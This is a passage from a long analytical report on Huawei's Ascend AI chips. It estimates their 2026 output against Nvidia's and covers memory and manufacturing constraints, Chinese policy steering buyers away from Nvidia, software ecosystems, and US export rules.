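In September 2026, Huawei had no plan for a full expansion of its AI chip sales abroad because, as Xu Zhijun told reporters in Shanghai, "we don't have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). The planned launch in South Korea is therefore likely to be small. The older 910C had already sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*).

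Xu's statement partly served his interest, because a supplier that says it has sold out encourages customers to order early. But prices support it. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about US$37,000, for a card with one 950DT, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributed such increases to the soaring cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

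Epoch AI, which has published the most detailed outside estimate of Huawei's output, expects the company to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Together, those chips would have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year.

### Counting the chips by their memory

Epoch AI thinks memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish, so it estimated how many chips Huawei could equip from each source of memory.

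The 950PR does not need HBM. The estimate for this chip relies on a Tom's Hardware report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT could probably supply enough cheaper memory for that many chips.

The 910C uses the foreign HBM that Chinese buyers stockpiled in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but Huawei would have used 7.6 million if one chip in five failed in assembly. After similar losses, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because smuggled memory probably replaced part of the stockpile in 2025, for a total of 430,000.

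The 950DT needs newer HBM than the stockpile contained. Epoch AI thinks CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, can supply enough for 240,000 of these chips in 2026, and that smugglers can supply enough for 80,000. It assumes Huawei will ship a version with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144, because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the count. Epoch AI estimated them by treating above-usual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as income from smuggling, then dividing it by an assumed price of US$15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

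The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. But half of the total comes from Huawei's reported plans for the 950PR, so the two figures are not fully independent. Huawei may fall short of both figures, because in September the 950PR was still scarce and the 950DT was still in testing.

### Converting the chips into H100s

The next step is to divide each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100. In FP8, the 950 does 1 PFLOPS and the H100 does 1.979, so each 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 910C has no FP8 circuits, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in FP16.

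Sources differ slightly on the 910C's rating. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put it at 0.752 PFLOPS, compared with 0.989 for the H100, a ratio of 0.76. The total in the 2026 estimate is consistent with a rating of 0.78 PFLOPS, or 0.79 of an H100. The table uses the higher figure. Using the lower one would reduce Huawei's total by only about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

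| Chip | Number made in 2026 | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| All Ascend | 1.5 million | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 on average | 23 million |

In total computing power, Huawei's 880,000 is 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has on average nearly seven times the computing power of a Huawei chip. If Huawei's output were at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range and Nvidia's at the bottom, Huawei's total would be 6% of Nvidia's.

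The result does not depend heavily on the weaker assumptions. Without smuggled memory, Huawei would make 230,000 fewer chips and its share would fall to about 3.1%. The share would also be about 3.1% if the 950DT slipped entirely into 2027.

### What the ratings leave out

H100-equivalents measure a chip's speed on paper, but customers get less of that speed from Huawei's chips because its software is weaker. Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, compared with 79% on paper. If all of Huawei's chips lost as much, its share of Nvidia's output would fall from 3.8% to about 2.9%. This adjustment is rough because the tests covered only one chip and Huawei's software has had time to improve since.

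The measure also leaves out memory speed, which matters most when a model is generating its answer. Huawei does better on this. Epoch AI calculated that the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 will have 1.4% of the total memory speed of Nvidia's chips, but only about 0.5% of their arithmetic speed. The same calculation for all 1.5 million Ascend chips gives Huawei between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total memory speed. So for some kinds of inference, "less than 4%" is slightly too low.

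Epoch AI judged Huawei's 950DT equal to Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, assuming that the 950DT cost about US$20,000. By September Huawei was quoting US$37,000, and at that price the B300 would offer nearly twice as much memory speed per dollar as the 950DT. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy a B300 may have to pay Huawei's price anyway.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

HBM is harder to make than ordinary computer memory, and Chinese companies have only begun to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month. These rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

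Huawei will have to share this HBM with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese chip designers. The forecast gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's output in 2026 and 65% in 2028. It also allows five months between the start of work on a memory wafer and the completion of an AI chip. Much of the capacity CXMT adds in late 2026 will therefore reach Huawei's customers in 2027.

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make just the 240,000 950DTs in 2026, or about 121,000 H100-equivalents. By 2028 it could make nearly a million H100-equivalents a year. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million by then, so Huawei's would still be around 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the forecast's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much.

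Nvidia's lead over Huawei depends less on memory supply in 2028 than in 2026. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 its advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte rises to nine times, which leaves its output about 100 times as large. Part of that change depends on a guess that Nvidia will put less memory in its 2028 chips because memory has become so expensive. The forecast assumes 256 gigabytes per chip, while earlier reports suggested 1,000.

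The 1% figure understates what Huawei could make without foreign memory because it leaves out the 950PR, whose cheaper memory can also come from CXMT. If Huawei made all 750,000 of those as well, its output with Chinese memory would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2.2% of Nvidia's. Huawei could use cheaper memory in later chips too, but those chips would suit fewer tasks, and Epoch AI sees no sign of this in the specifications Huawei has published for chips up to 2029.

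Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output further, but not enough to match Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied to it, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. That much HBM would cost more than US$40 billion, and Epoch AI considers the quantity implausible.

Processor supply may also limit Huawei's output. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September 2026 that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand, and that Ascend and Huawei's phones both needed them. He added that there was enough capacity for the phones Huawei then planned to ship. Epoch AI says that if SMIC cannot make enough processors, its memory-based figures would be upper limits on what Huawei could make from Chinese parts.

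### Chinese memory in 2030

CXMT's expansion should continue after 2028. Analysts expect it to triple its total memory capacity by 2030, and the share it devotes to HBM could rise from 9% to more than 30%. Its HBM capacity would then be about ten times what it was at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI also tried a more generous assumption, that all Chinese memory makers together would start two million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei might then make between 12 million and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still 12% to 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028. This estimate is much rougher than the others because it depends on the Ascend 980, a Huawei chip with no published specifications.

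### Other estimates

McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a similar comparison in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. He started from the upper end of public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output rather than from memory supply, assumed output would keep growing, and multiplied the number of chips by their rated speeds. He also ran a second scenario with twice as many Huawei chips.

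| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Nvidia chips in 2026 | Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, main scenario | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high scenario | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.8% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 5.9 million | 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

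The high scenario is closer to later estimates, at least for 2025. McGuire assumed in it that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, which he described as double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates the same number. Yet Huawei's output is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, because each chip is so much weaker that even a large error in the number of chips makes little difference.

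The high scenario for 2027, in which Huawei makes four million 950s, is harder to believe. If each chip used four stacks of HBM, Huawei would need 16 million stacks, more than China's 2024 stockpile. Chinese suppliers are providing enough HBM for only about a million chips in 2026. But McGuire could not have known that Huawei would bring the first version of the 960 forward to early 2027. If half of the four million chips were 960s, which are twice as fast, Huawei's share would be about 3% instead of 2%.

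McGuire argued that the United States should keep its export controls, and Huawei's weakness supports his case. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has the opposite interest because he wants to sell more chips in China. He said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman examined that claim in July 2025 and found some support for it in the specifications of individual chips. The memory speed of Chinese chips had grown by 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for other chips. They thought China could draw level in the next generation if this continued, but warned that the controls on HBM might break the trend. The trend did not continue, and Huawei's 950DT reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 22 for Nvidia's Rubin.

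Other optimistic forecasts measure market share rather than output. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales for AI servers in China as Nvidia retreated. This is compatible with the low estimates of output, because Huawei can have the largest share of the Chinese market and still leave many orders unfilled if Nvidia can hardly sell there.

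### LogicFolding

Even if Chinese companies solve the memory shortage, Huawei's chips will still be weaker than Nvidia's. SMIC's process for the 950 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond 5-nanometre technology before 2030. Huawei plans to get around this limit by stacking one layer of circuits on another, which it calls LogicFolding. He Tingbo, the head of its chip business, introduced the technique in May 2026 as part of the Tau Scaling framework that Ren has backed.

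Stacking two layers of transistors fits up to twice as many into the same area without shrinking them. It also shortens the wires, because a signal that would have crossed the chip can go straight up to the other layer. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, so shortening that path can speed up the whole chip. The two layers need a very large number of connections between them. Factories make these connections by hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on each layer directly, without solder.

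Huawei hopes eventually to stack memory on the processor in the same way. In a conventional AI chip, data enters and leaves through the processor's edges. Doubling the length of a processor's sides quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for memory connections. Memory above the processor could connect across its whole surface.

Huawei has begun by using LogicFolding in phones. The Kirin 9050 Pro processor in its Mate 90, launched in autumn 2026, uses the technique, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Highlights Continuous Innovation, Securing Competitive Edge Through Technological Breakthroughs* (2026), a Huawei press release. The company stacked only the most important parts of the chip. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre, 41% lower power consumption and a 13% higher clock speed.

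A customer cannot have the last two gains together. Epoch AI found that Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip running at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts, and its predecessor at 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage:

(2.5 / 2.75) × (0.9 / 1.1)² = 0.61

The lower settings alone would therefore save about 39%. If Huawei is right that the two chips perform equally well at these settings, stacking is still useful, because it lets the new chip run more slowly without doing less work.

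### Why Ascend has to wait until 2030

Large chips are much harder to stack because they are more likely to contain defects, and a defect in either layer can ruin the stack. Epoch AI's example is an earlier Kirin processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors working. A stack needs two good layers, so about half of the small stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7), but fewer than 2% of the large ones. With processors the size of the 950's, roughly one stack in eight would work.

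A factory could avoid some of this waste by testing the processors first and stacking only the good ones. But LogicFolding relies mainly on machines that bond two uncut wafers, so a good processor can end up on top of a bad one.

Heat is another problem, because the lower layer in a stack has to lose its heat through or around the upper one. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds. Phones also sell in the tens of millions, which gives Huawei's manufacturers plenty of practice before they try a large chip. Huawei plans three more generations of stacked phone processors before its first stacked AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030.

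China has some advantages here. Its companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. American export controls do not explicitly cover most of the bonding and polishing machines. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Chinese demand for such machines is therefore growing, although Besi's figures do not show how much comes from Huawei's suppliers.

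Huawei's own plans suggest slow progress after the first step. It expects the number of transistors per square millimetre in its phone processors to rise from 238 million in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, or about 5% a year. It then aims for 400 million in 2031, which would match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. It may need a third layer to get there, which would require more of the equipment that the controls cover. A stacked chip would also use more power and cost more than a single layer made with a real 1.4-nanometre process.

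Nvidia also plans to stack processors, and to do so sooner than Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips in 2028 to have two layers made with a 1.6-nanometre process, for a combined density of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. If both companies keep to their plans, Huawei's phone processors of 2031 will be less dense than Nvidia's AI chips of 2028.

### Ren's prediction that China will overtake the United States

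Forecasts to 2030 suggest that Ren's prediction would take a long time to come true, though they cannot prove it wrong because he gave no date. If Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, all Chinese chipmakers together will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is just under 5% of Nvidia's output, and a smaller share of the total for all American AI chip designers.

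Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's output will roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028. If it kept doubling and Huawei's output tripled every year, Huawei would catch up in about 2034. But even in the generous scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output only doubles each year until 2030, and at that rate Huawei would gain on Nvidia only if Nvidia's growth slowed.

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made four times as many. But another fourfold underestimate would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia in 2026, because Huawei would have to make 26 times its estimated output to match Nvidia. Much of Huawei's 2025 output also relied on stocks of processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which are running out.

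Nvidia's foreign suppliers also complicate the comparison with "the United States". TSMC makes its processors, and South Korean companies supply much of its memory. China could make more advanced chips domestically than the United States does and still have much less AI computing power. Huawei has to replace the work of companies in several countries, while Nvidia can buy from the best of them.

For Ren to be right about AI chips, Huawei would probably need LogicFolding to work in large processors, or SMIC would need Chinese EUV machines. According to Huxiu, Yu said in September 2026 that China was still developing such machines. Epoch AI does not expect them to be ready until after 2030. Huawei could then start to catch up in the 2030s, but its published plans do not show it overtaking Nvidia before that decade.

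## How Chinese AI companies and policy turned to Huawei, 2025 to 2026

Huawei cannot make enough Ascend chips to meet Chinese demand, but the Chinese government has still discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips, mostly through unpublished instructions. The government's published plans support Chinese AI chips in general, so they also benefit Huawei's domestic rivals.

### Ren's meeting with Xi Jinping

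On 17 February 2025 Xi met the heads of China's leading private companies in Beijing. *What did China's leading tech executives discuss* (Diep Anh, 2025) describes it as the largest such gathering since 2018. Six guests gave speeches, and Xinhua's official account, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), lists Ren first. The others were the heads of the carmaker BYD, the feed producer New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended but did not speak, although his company had just become famous around the world.

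Xi asked the entrepreneurs to serve the country and promised that companies under every form of ownership would compete on equal terms. He named no company in Xinhua's account of his speech. In foreign coverage of the guests, Fortune (2025) put Huawei under the heading "National champions".

Four days later People's Daily published a summary of the entrepreneurs' remarks. Ren told Xi that worries about China's "lack of core and soul" had eased, according to The Vibes' *China's concerns about lack of chips have eased, says Huawei founder* (2025). A technology minister coined the phrase in 1999, using "core" for chips and "soul" for operating systems. HarmonyOS supported Ren's claim about operating systems, but the claim was premature for AI chips, because Huawei still relied heavily on processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

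A gloomier version of the speech had already spread on Chinese social media. In it, Ren called the technology sector's successes "superficial" and described the next five years as a "window of life and death", according to Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025). The leak is unconfirmed, though it fits what outsiders later learned about Huawei's suppliers better than the official summary does. That doesn't prove it is authentic, because a forger could have guessed the same things.

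Senior leaders have stayed in touch with Ren since the meeting. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier who attended it, visited Huawei's chip laboratory in spring 2026 and talked with Ren there. Ding urged leading technology companies to make breakthroughs "from 0 to 1", meaning inventions rather than improvements, according to Central News Agency's *Ding Xuexiang Investigates Huawei Chip Basic Technology Laboratory* (2026).

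### What the published plans contain

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy by 2035. The council told officials to "support breakthrough innovation in AI chips and the cultivation of enabling software ecosystems". It also asked for faster progress on very large computing clusters, which Huawei was already building, and promised to support AI with state funding and government purchasing. The plan does not mention Huawei or any other chipmaker.

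The government published the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw its call for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies" as a sign that China's leaders now put much more weight on self-reliance. The plan commits to developing high-performance AI chips and the basic software for them. It also provides for government purchases of computing services and more state buying of products that Chinese companies have developed independently.

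Its passages on AI chips and computing name no company either, but two of its policies could benefit Huawei. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University noted that "leading enterprises" will have more freedom to choose their technical methods, partners and spending on state-funded projects. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the government to move organisations from their own small data centres to large cloud services such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. She cited a Chinese estimate that cloud use is about 28% in China, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Scattered data centres compete for the same scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently.

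Neither document requires a company to buy Chinese chips. A government that wanted only to replace Nvidia could do so just as well with chips from several suppliers, and might prefer that to depending on one.

### The instructions to avoid Nvidia

Officials went further in private. News reports, usually with unnamed sources, are the only evidence of what they told companies to do.

The first target was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules on sales to China. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 but allowed sales again that summer, and Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter to July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Chinese officials then discouraged the big technology companies from buying the chip, citing security. In August they were reportedly telling data centres to buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers, according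 to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. Customs officers began cracking down on Nvidia imports at Chinese ports in early October, Tom's Hardware reported.

The strictest instruction came to light in November 2025, when two people told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. One private company had already suspended a project in the north-west that was going to use Nvidia chips.

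This rule could affect most of the market, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. Reuters counted more than US$100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021. But its sources did not say which agency had issued the instruction, and it was unclear whether the rule covered the whole country. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force. The entry relies on press reports, so it does not independently confirm the ban.

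Early in 2026, the US government licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, on condition that Chinese customers used the chips inside China. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, so it is much better than the H20. But Beijing told the same customers to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Because the two requirements conflicted, Nvidia had not shipped any H200s to them by the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

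The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, after Chinese officials began approving imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped selling the chip to China later that month, although it still had American approval.

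Those 600,000 chips have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese technology companies wanted them and had no domestic substitute in that quantity. Two unnamed people gave the 600,000 figure, but even half as many chips would have added a lot to China's supply. Beijing was evidently willing to leave its AI companies short of computing power rather than let them depend on Nvidia again.

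The companies got round the shortage by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Tencent and Alibaba, two of Huawei's largest customers, were still relying on these chips when the US government moved to restrict this use in November 2026. They warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

### Orders, revenue and market share

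Huawei expected about US$12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from US$7.5 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that Huawei had based the forecast on orders it had already received from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

The business is growing fast but brought in only about 6% of Huawei's total revenue in 2025. Nvidia made US$33.8 billion from data-centre processors in the three months to July 2025, about three times what Huawei forecasts for its business in the whole of 2026.

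The US$12 billion forecast may be too low. If Huawei ships 1.5 million chips in 2026, that is US$8,000 per chip, whereas Huawei quoted about US$37,000 in September for a card with one 950DT. But most of its chips are cheaper models, and customers placed many of the orders before prices rose. Huawei also keeps a large number of chips for its own cloud business and may count the income from renting them out separately.

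By August 2025 Huawei's cloud business had more than 238,000 Ascend cards in the south-western province of Guizhou, according to a speech by Huawei board member Tao Jingwen, translated by Geopolitechs. That is nearly half the number Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped in 2024, so Huawei must be one of its own biggest customers. Tao put the site's total speed at 75,800 PFLOPS, or about 0.32 PFLOPS per card. That is less than half the speed of a 910C, so most of the cards were probably older models. Over the previous year, the number of customers renting Ascend chips from Huawei had grown from 321 to 1,714.

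Nvidia told Reuters that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero by late 2025. Bernstein analysts put the share at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8% in the coming years. The zero figure covers only new sales, as Chinese companies kept the Nvidia chips they already had.

Most forecasts give a combined share for all Chinese chipmakers, so Huawei's own share must be smaller. In December 2025 the research firm TrendForce predicted that Chinese chipmakers would have about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Bernstein thought they might eventually meet up to 80% of demand. TrendForce probably assumed more imports than China allowed, in which case the Chinese share will be higher than half.

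### CANN and the cost of leaving CUDA

Developers have been slower than officials to give up Nvidia, mainly because of its software. They usually write AI models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. A line of PyTorch might tell the computer to multiply two large tables of numbers, but it does not specify how a particular chip should do so. A small program called a kernel divides the calculation among the chip's arithmetic units and brings in each number from memory when they need it. Nvidia's CUDA software provides kernels for its chips, and Huawei's CANN provides them for Ascend chips. Both also include tools for writing new kernels and for passing data between chips.

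A model that uses only common PyTorch operations can be fairly easy to move to Ascend processors. Huawei's plug-in sends each operation to CANN instead of CUDA, so the developer may need to change only a few lines of code. But companies that train large models write many of their own kernels to make the most of their hardware. A CUDA kernel splits its work among thousands of small threads. An Ascend processor has one kind of unit for multiplying blocks of numbers and another for other arithmetic, and the programmer has to keep both supplied with data. Engineers therefore have to redesign the kernel, not just translate it.

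A few bad kernels can slow down a whole model. Suppose a new chip runs 95% of a model's work as fast as the old one, but takes ten times as long on the other 5% because of a poor kernel. The total time is then 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 times the original, so the new chip looks 31% slower even though its circuits are just as fast. Epoch AI describes CANN as far less mature than CUDA.

Training exposes more of these faults than inference does. It needs a second set of kernels to calculate the corrections to the parameters. Two chips may also round the same calculation differently, which is usually harmless in a single answer, but the differences can build up over weeks of training. If a run then goes wrong, the developer has to work out whether the cause is the model, CANN or a faulty chip.

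In August 2025 Tao said that Huawei had made CANN fully open source. But the following month Xu Zhijun said Huawei would open the code by the end of the year, except for the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, where it would open only the interfaces. Outside engineers can use the open code to find out why an operation is slow and fix it without waiting for Huawei. This mostly helps companies with specialists who can write kernels. Better PyTorch support helps many more developers, because they can use Ascend without learning CANN.

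Neither change converts companies' existing CUDA kernels. Developers choose a system mainly because other people have already tested nearly everything they want to do on it. Openness matters less, since much of CUDA is closed. Tom's Hardware reports that CANN is thought to have more than four million developers, but that count does not measure how many use it regularly.

### DeepSeek's attempts to use Ascend

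DeepSeek has had more success using Ascend chips for inference than for training. In 2025, Huawei successfully tested inference on the CloudMatrix 384 with R1, a model DeepSeek had already trained.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers helping. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the trouble delayed the model. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between chips and weak software. The account is plausible because these problems matter most in training.

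In the same month, DeepSeek said it had designed a number format for the next generation of Chinese chips. 8-bit numbers cover a limited range, so software stores them in groups with a shared scaling factor. In DeepSeek's format, called UE8M0, every scaling factor is a power of two, such as 8 or 1/16. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the chip can apply the factor with very simple circuits.

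Investors took DeepSeek's remark as an endorsement of Chinese chips, and Chinese chip shares soared. Geopolitechs doubted that the remark meant DeepSeek was committing itself to those chips. DeepSeek did not name a chip, but it cannot have meant Huawei's 910C, which has no FP8 circuits. A month later, Huawei announced the Ascend 950, which has them.

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it had let Huawei's engineers work on the model before the launch, but not Nvidia's or AMD's. Huawei said all its Ascend SuperPoDs could run V4 on launch day. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses offered the model within hours. Other users could still run it on Nvidia chips, because DeepSeek published it in standard formats.

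Huawei adapted its systems to run V4 for inference, but this does not show where DeepSeek trained the model. Tom's Hardware says DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on Huawei's chips, which may refer only to the computers that answer users' questions. The article also says Chinese companies would remain short of good training hardware until the 950DT arrived.

Early access still mattered commercially. New models normally run well on Nvidia chips first, and owners of other chips have to wait. With V4, a company that bought Ascend chips could offer one of China's most popular models immediately. Cloud companies brought forward their orders, and the price of the 950PR reportedly rose by about 20%.

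China Telecom says it trained a model on Ascend chips, which suggests that training on them has become more practical since DeepSeek's attempt failed. But China Telecom is state-owned, so it had more reason than DeepSeek to persevere with Chinese chips and to publicise the result.

### Pangu and the aim of becoming Nvidia

Huawei also develops its own AI models, called Pangu, and sells them mainly to businesses. The models gave Huawei a way to prove that Ascend chips could handle training. In May 2025 its researchers reported training a Pangu model with 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using 30% of the chips' rated speed. But Huawei's researchers could get help from the people who had designed the chips and written CANN, so their success did not mean that an outside company could do the same.

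Two months later, critics accused Huawei of basing another Pangu model on Alibaba's Qwen. The Huawei laboratory responsible denied having built it by further training another company's model. Geopolitechs accepts the account of a whistleblower who said that one team had repackaged Qwen while another, slower team did the original work. Soon afterwards, Huawei's cloud business reportedly began a reorganisation affecting thousands of staff, to concentrate on computing and Ascend.

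Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, has since described models as secondary. In September 2026, Huawei published a summary of his talk to newly hired graduates. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) translates the summary. In computing, Guo said, "Huawei's goal is to become Nvidia." He did not think the company's main advantage lay in having its own large models, and said it should instead help customers build theirs and make sure that any model in the world runs well on Ascend.

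Guo also argued that AI was changing so quickly that Nvidia's advantage in software might not last. For example, AI models could rewrite CUDA kernels for other chips. But Huawei's Chinese competitors and Nvidia have access to the same tools, which would make it easier to leave CUDA without giving anyone a particular reason to choose CANN.

Guo told the recruits that China was relatively behind in computing power, about equal in talent and ahead in industrial data. A year earlier, Tao had told business customers that companies led by Huawei should already be able to overcome most of the American restrictions on computing. Guo's assessment is more credible because it matches the production figures and he was not trying to sell anything.

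Unlike Nvidia, Huawei competes directly in cloud computing with Alibaba and Tencent, which are among the biggest buyers of its chips. When Ascend chips are scarce, any that Huawei keeps for its own cloud leave fewer for them, so they have a reason to look for other suppliers or design their own chips.

### Huawei's Chinese rivals

According to China Daily, Ren said in his June 2025 interview, "Many Chinese chip firms perform well. Huawei is just one of them." He was playing down American warnings about Ascend, but China did have other chipmakers.

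Cambricon, listed in Shanghai, is the best known of the specialists. During the rally of August 2025, its share price overtook that of the distiller Kweichow Moutai to become the highest on the mainland's stock exchanges, which reflected investors' hopes more than Cambricon's sales. MetaX, Moore Threads, Enflame and Biren also make AI chips, and Triolo noted that several such companies had raised money on the Shanghai and Hong Kong exchanges around the turn of 2026. Huawei has no publicly traded shares and funds its chip development largely from its other businesses.

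Alibaba and Baidu are a different kind of competitor because they design AI chips and can use them in their own large cloud businesses. Baidu said in April 2025 that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun chips. That September, state television showed a China Unicom data centre in the western province of Qinghai that ran entirely on Chinese AI chips, most of them Alibaba's. Huawei could not count on winning orders even from state-owned companies such as China Unicom.

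The reported rule for state-funded data centres helps all these companies because it requires Chinese chips, but not specifically Huawei's Ascend. Huawei's clearest advantage over them is its reported priority at SMIC, where several of them also need manufacturing capacity. In August 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that three factories for Huawei's chips were under construction, and that smaller designers such as Cambricon, MetaX and Biren would probably have better access to SMIC once the factories opened.

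## Tighter US chip rules and a criminal conviction, November 2026

On 16 November 2026, ten days before The New York Times published its interview with Ren, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of Nvidia chips in other countries. On 24 November, a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei of fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The rule gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei already cannot make them fast enough. The verdict could bring a large fine, but American restrictions had already cut off most of the business Huawei might have lost because of it.

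### Why Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad

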